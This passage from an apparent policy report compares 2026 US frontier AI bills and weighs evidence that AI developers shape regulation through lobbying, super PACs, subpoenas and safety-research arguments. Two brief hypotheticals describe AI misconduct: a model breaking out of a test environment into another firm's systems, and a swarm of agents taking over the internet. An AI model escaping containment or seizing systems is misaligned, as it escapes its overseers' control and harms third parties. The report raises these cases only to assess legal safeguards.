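Federal legislation was moving slowly when the companies signed the accord. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. A week later, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven AI bills that had passed committee, none of which had reached the House floor. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the White House meeting, said agreement was "elusive" and that technical progress had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete.

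By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table shows where the bills differ, and its third column lists the developers' proposals that each most resembles.

| Bill | What it adds | Similar proposals by developers | Status on 4 December 2026 |
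|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Lori Trahan | The shared system of evaluations and blocking powers, without binding federal safety standards | Audits and incident reports in Anthropic's and OpenAI's June plans | Introduced in the House in July, then revised |
| MONITOR Act, by Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of any advanced model | Altman's 2023 request for licences; Hassabis's plan for compulsory tests | Introduced in the Senate that week |
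| SAFE AI Act, by Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Amodei's November principles | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

These resemblances do not mean that the developers endorsed the bills. OpenAI said in September that it expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned, but it named no federal bill. Anthropic had its own draft. In November Amodei proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The SAFE AI Act matches several of these, though its evaluators would work for the government, whereas Anthropic chose its own. Amodei still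 rejects stopping or pausing AI altogether, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Meta's essay is incompatible with the MONITOR Act because the bill would require the approval that Zuckerberg wants to avoid.

The accord and the three bills would have very different effects if a model broke out of a test environment and entered another firm's systems. Under the accord, the developer's directors would receive a report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act already included incident reports and outside audits, so the government might learn of the break-in and could consider it before the model's release. The MONITOR Act would let officials refuse to approve the model afterwards, but a licence for release does little to prevent harm during testing. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills aimed squarely at development. Under it, a government evaluator inside the company might notice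 the problem earlier, and the affected firm could hold the developer liable.

The bills also mark a change on preemption. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan as a cosponsor, still aimed at uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, all three bills left stronger state laws in place, as requested in the civil-society letter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

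They also say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. If so, developers already need the government's agreement for some releases, and a statute would mainly give them published criteria and a clearer basis for challenging a refusal. Companies may therefore object to licensing less than they did when officials mostly left releases alone.

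The SAFE AI Act, the bill closest to what Amodei asked for, would also be slow to take effect, with most of its measures beginning eighteen months after it became law. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would not have started until mid-2028, about nine months after the end of the period in which Amodei fears a swarm of agents could take over the internet.

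## Evidence on how much influence developers have

Avoiding binding rules and shutting out rivals would both be forms of regulatory capture. Researchers have looked for capture in AI policy by interviewing insiders, coding news reports and counting the sources in letters to regulators, while journalists and campaign groups have added up the money companies spend on influencing policy. They have good evidence that companies try hard to shape the rules, but much less evidence of how much those efforts changed the rules.

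### What would count as capture

The main theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). An industry may want regulation because, for example, a licence requirement keeps out new competitors. It often gets its way because a few companies gain a lot while everyone else loses a little. If a rule saves one developer $20 million a year and costs 130 million households about 15 cents each, the developer will pay lobbyists to defend it, but no household has much reason to spend time opposing it.

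In a 2006 review of research on regulatory capture, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished a narrow sense of the term, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it, from a broad sense, in which special interests influence any kind of state intervention, including legislation. Frontier AI fits the broad sense better, because until recently hardly any agency had power over developers and the companies lobbied mainly over laws that had not yet been passed.

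Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use a stricter test in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They count a policy as capture only if it both goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Such a policy can be a rule that is too weak or one that keeps out rivals.

Critics usually point to access, spending, matching text or outcomes. Each has a plausible innocent explanation:

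| Evidence | Example | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to officials | Model providers had workshops with the drafters of the EU code that other groups could not attend | The drafters needed technical facts that only developers had |
| Spending | OpenAI and Anthropic spent record sums on federal lobbying in 2026 | Companies may spend most when they expect to lose |
| Matching text | Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for a change that the code's third draft then made | The drafters had a legal reason to make the same change |
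| Outcomes | California legislators dropped audits from SB 53 to answer opponents | They also needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed a stricter bill |

Outcomes are the most important evidence but the hardest to interpret, because one has to know what the public would have chosen. Surveys give a rough idea. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites a British survey in which 72 percent of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI. But that answer doesn't show whether they would prefer a 72-hour or a 15-day deadline for incident reports. Experts also disagree about the goal of regulation. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI rules should achieve, they got 14 different answers, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. Experts might therefore disagree about whether a mild law reflects capture or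 sensible caution.

### Interviews with policy experts

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people at American universities, research organisations and think tanks, along with a congressional staffer and a former one. Four interviews were with experts from European or British groups. The researchers did not contact anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The experts most often chose:

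- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews).** Companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by presenting their own safety frameworks as the natural model for a law.
- **Advocacy (13).** Lobbyists and executives meet officials in private, at panels and over dinner.
- **Academic capture (10).** Companies fund research, and academics depend on them for computing power.
- **Information management (9).** Companies withhold facts about their models or release only favourable ones.
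- **Status (7).** Politicians defer to technical experts and like to be seen with famous executives.
- **Media capture (7).** Companies pay for sponsored articles and host events with news outlets.

In describing agenda-setting, a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details. The staffer compared an official in that argument to someone disputing the military's own statistics with the military. The official may have a sound objection to the policy but will still lose the argument about the numbers.

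Even so, most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The former staffer said that a large company may support a law that writes its existing practices into regulation, because complying costs it little and competitors are forced to meet the same standard. Anthropic said something similar, in more favourable terms, when it endorsed SB 53.

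The interviews are better evidence about which methods companies use than about how well those methods work, because experts can observe lobbying more easily than its effect on a bill. The list of methods may also have prompted some answers, and the sample was not random. The interviews took place before California's legislature passed SB 1047 and before any state had a frontier safety law, so the experts were partly predicting what companies would do.

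### News reports and letters to regulators

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. According to the AI Accountability Lab's summary of the paper, the articles were published around the time of four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances, and the most common types were attempts to shape the public debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of existing law.

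The paper states that it did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Its method could not do so, because a company's claim that rules stifle innovation may fit one of the patterns whether or not any lawmaker believes it. The choice of events also matters, because reporters at a summit on AI rules are likely to write about companies' attempts to influence those rules.

Public comments to government agencies offer a more systematic record. When an American agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can send a comment, and the agency usually publishes it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected comments on 40 such requests about AI from ten federal agencies. The researchers excluded near-identical campaign letters and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, leaving 2,664 comments. They used language models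 to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared different kinds of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

Tran and colleagues tested for information capture, in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. The results did not fit this idea. Comments from universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites, although their trade associations cited legal and government sources two to three times as often as individual firms did. Tran and colleagues point out that this pattern is hard to reconcile with the industry's own calls for evidence-based policy.

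However, a low citation count doesn't prove that businesses have little information to offer. A developer might tell an agency that a proper test for biological risks takes six weeks. It learned this from its own work, so it has no article to cite, and the agency can't easily check the claim. Such a statement could influence a rule more than a page of references. The business group also includes companies of every kind, so its averages may not describe frontier developers.

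The researchers also checked how often commenters cite their own work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society groups and ten were businesses, so if regulators hear too much from organisations that promote their own research, industry is only part of the problem.

Tran and colleagues could not test whether the comments changed any rules, partly because many of the 40 requests have not led to a regulation. They summarise research from other fields, which gives mixed results. Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules and found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies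 often discuss comments they reject so that they can defend the rule in court. Computer-based comparisons of large numbers of comments with the final rules have found weak associations at best.

These methods would be hard to apply to American frontier AI laws in any case. Governors' offices and legislators settled the important changes to the California and New York bills, and although researchers can compare drafts, much of the negotiation left no public record.

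### Lobbying budgets

Companies in the United States must file quarterly reports on their federal lobbying spending. The table gives figures for the second quarter of 2026 from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
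| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

The amounts for Anthropic and OpenAI were records, up 26 percent and almost 18 percent in three months. The combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia then rose from $4.4 million in the second quarter to about $7.5 million in the third, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most of any large technology company, at $5.9 million.

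These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. Meta's lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy, so its budget is weak evidence of how hard it lobbied on frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) counts only AI lobbying and reports that clients of all kinds paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for it in 2025.

The sums are small for companies of this size. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI would spend less than $5 million a year on federal lobbying. The federal figures leave out lobbying of state governments, which have made all the binding American rules on frontier developers so far.

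### Election money on both sides

The companies and their investors have put much more into elections, mostly through super PACs. These are committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts to support or attack candidates, provided they don't coordinate with a campaign. Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, listed the largest in February:

- Leading the Future had $125 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave much of it, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is another major backer.
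- Groups that Meta funds planned to spend $65 million.
- A group that Anthropic funds, Public First Action, had $20 million from the company. It supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

By late September, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). The centre, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, says the donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to resist regulation.

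Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that Leading the Future wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Politico reported that the group had spent well over $1 million against him by late spring. Groups backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature.

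Stan describes Leading the Future as backed by OpenAI, while Politico and Sludge attribute the money to Brockman, OpenAI's president. The difference matters because in May OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that built on New York's law, while Leading the Future was trying to end the career of that law's sponsor. Even if the money was Brockman's own, a state legislator could reasonably wonder which position OpenAI really held.

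Wins and losses would be a poor measure of this spending's influence. Groups that want a good record back candidates who are already ahead, and a candidate attacked by an unpopular industry can use the attack to raise money. The more important effect may be on politicians who are never attacked. A legislator in another state who has seen what happened to Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not appear in any count. There is no good evidence yet of how often this happens.

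### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, on several nonprofits that had criticised it. The nonprofits included Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's court case with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's conversion into a more conventional business.

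Encode's Nathan Calvin made the matter public that October, saying that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for records of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

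OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved, because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side soon after the case began. He described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit. Both groups said that Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's explanation justifies some of the demands. A company being sued by a competitor has a fair reason to ask whether the competitor is paying for outside support, and Encode chose to take part in the case. The explanation does less to justify demanding messages about SB 53, because the lawsuit did not concern that bill. OpenAI could argue that the messages might have revealed a link to Musk, but asking about funding would have been more direct. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the episode did not look good.

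The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed before Calvin spoke out, but they burdened the groups that received them. A document request can be routine for a large company, but a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to hire a lawyer and stop other work. Other small groups might hesitate to criticise a developer as a result, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

### Safety research as a reason to wait

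Developers may also influence rules through their technical work. In a 2003 study of file-sharing software, the legal scholar Tim Wu distinguished between using technology to avoid an existing law and trying to change the law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that technology can help companies do both. For example, a company might train a model on artificial records generated from real ones and argue that privacy law does not cover the artificial ones.

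Yew and Judge's main example of changing the law is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies describe these tests as rigorous when they present their own safety frameworks, but describe the same science as immature when lawmakers propose binding rules. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the government in 2023 that it should help the science of testing mature. Yew and Judge think the two descriptions support each other, because the tests seem good enough for voluntary commitments while their immaturity calls for more research, some of it funded by the companies, before anything becomes compulsory.

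They do not say that the tests are useless or that companies run them in bad faith. The two descriptions can both be true. If a model gives a novice working instructions for a weapon during a test, the developer has reliable evidence that the model can do so. If the model fails to, the developer has learned much less, because a better-designed test might have elicited the instructions. The immaturity of the tests is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a poor reason to oppose a law that only requires developers to run tests and publish the results.

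Anthropic's later conduct partly supports its original explanation. The company had argued for disclosure first and detailed rules later, and in June 2026 it asked for mandatory outside evaluations, which a company that only wanted delay would have had little reason to do. But by then the states had passed their laws or were about to, and none of those laws requires an outsider to judge whether a model is safe.

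Yew and Judge rely mostly on companies' public statements, so they show how the argument works better than whether it persuaded anyone. Their closest link to a law is Google's 2021 request that the EU exempt open-source software from the AI Act for the sake of innovation. The final Act includes such an exemption, with some exceptions. Many universities and small developers also wanted one, so even this example doesn't show that Google's request was decisive.

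### Expertise, rivalry and other lobbies

Some contact between developers and regulators is unavoidable. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, von Knebel notes that governments struggle to recruit specialists because companies pay more, and that some risks may be visible only to people working close to the frontier. Rules written without that knowledge could require tests that nobody can run. He also warns that officials who learn only from companies are easy to capture. The closed workshops on the EU code gave officials access to developers' knowledge but also carried the risk of capture.

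Developers also lobby against one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over liability in Illinois. Legislators benefit because one company's experts will point out weaknesses in another's proposal. But rivalry protects the public only where the companies disagree. The federal plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all left discrimination out of the rules for frontier models, and no rival developer had a commercial reason to object.

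Ball disputes the idea that technology companies use regulation to keep out competitors. He argues that in recent decades they have very rarely lobbied for such rules, and have more often found ways to profit from existing ones. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly agreed that using regulation to exclude competitors was not their main concern. The clearest counterexample is the licensing that OpenAI and Microsoft proposed in 2023, though OpenAI's June 2026 plan no longer included it. Ball's argument is a good answer to the charge that developers want strict rules to shut out rivals, but it doesn't address the more common charge that they want weak rules.

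He also expects pressure from industries that AI threatens. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could urge a central AI regulator to slow the technology down, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's work. Some of these groups already spend as much on lobbying as developers do. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and that an association of songwriters and music publishers spent more on lobbyists than Anthropic did. Legislators who deal with copyright therefore hear from wealthy interests on both sides, whereas job applicants who fear a biased hiring tool have no trade association with a similar budget.

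Advocacy groups also have funders with their own interests. Public First Action's main known donor is a frontier developer that would gain if voters came to see safety as important. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. These ties don't show that the groups are wrong or take orders from donors. But a legislator who hears from a company and then from a nonprofit may not be hearing two fully independent views, so there is a good case for asking both who funds them.

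### How to make access more equal

The most common proposal is to publish more about who meets whom. Wei and colleagues found that most of their experts doubted this would be enough. One, at a European think tank, thought publishing lobbyists' meetings with politicians would help only slightly, although another cited American laws on lobbying and foreign agents as disclosure rules that the government enforces strictly. Europe's experience supports the doubters. The EU already publishes many meetings, and Corporate Europe Observatory used these records to count them in 2023, finding that companies still had most of them. Disclosure might achieve more in Washington, where companies report their lobbying spending and subjects but not each meeting.

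Disclosure also doesn't help groups that can't afford to attend. Governments could pay for public participation or make the industry pay. Since the 1980s, California's Public Utilities Commission has been able to order an electricity company to pay a consumer group's reasonable costs, including lawyers and expert witnesses, if the group contributed substantially to a decision. A similar rule for AI could let a civil-rights group hire an engineer to check a developer's claim that a bias test is impractical. California's long use of the scheme shows that it is workable. It is harder to show that decisions were better than they would have been without it, and the evidence of capture has the same difficulty.

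Money would help only if groups could take part early enough. An expert at another European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the period before anyone has drafted a law may matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. By that standard, civil society's workshop on the EU code came far too late. But earlier and wider consultation takes time, and Wei and colleagues concede that it could leave the rules even further behind the technology.

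Governments can also reduce their dependence on companies by hiring their own experts. An agency that can run a biological-risk test itself does not have to accept a developer's word that the test takes six weeks. Some of those experts will come from the companies and may return to them, which creates a conflict of interest. Wei and colleagues suggest stricter limits on the jobs officials can take after they leave, but acknowledge that such limits make it harder to recruit people with current knowledge. Von Knebel finds similar trade-offs in borrowing staff from companies, which builds expertise but brings the same conflict of interest, and in schemes that let a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision, which can turn into special treatment.

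Others draw the opposite lesson from capture theory. Dickinson argues that large technology companies will shape any new law meant to constrain them, so legislatures should mostly leave AI to general rules on negligence, fraud and contracts, which judges adapt case by case. No AI company wrote those rules, and they apply to everyone. But if weak regulation is also a form of capture, not legislating may be what some companies want. Courts also usually act only after harm has occurred.

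Ball would keep regulation but end the government's monopoly on it. Under his plan, a developer could choose to join one of several government-licensed private oversight bodies and in return get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. An industry would find it harder to capture several competing bodies than one agency. But developers would choose their own overseer, and the most lenient body could attract the most members. Ball's safeguards against this depend on the government supervising the private bodies well, so companies would still have a reason to try to influence a government agency.
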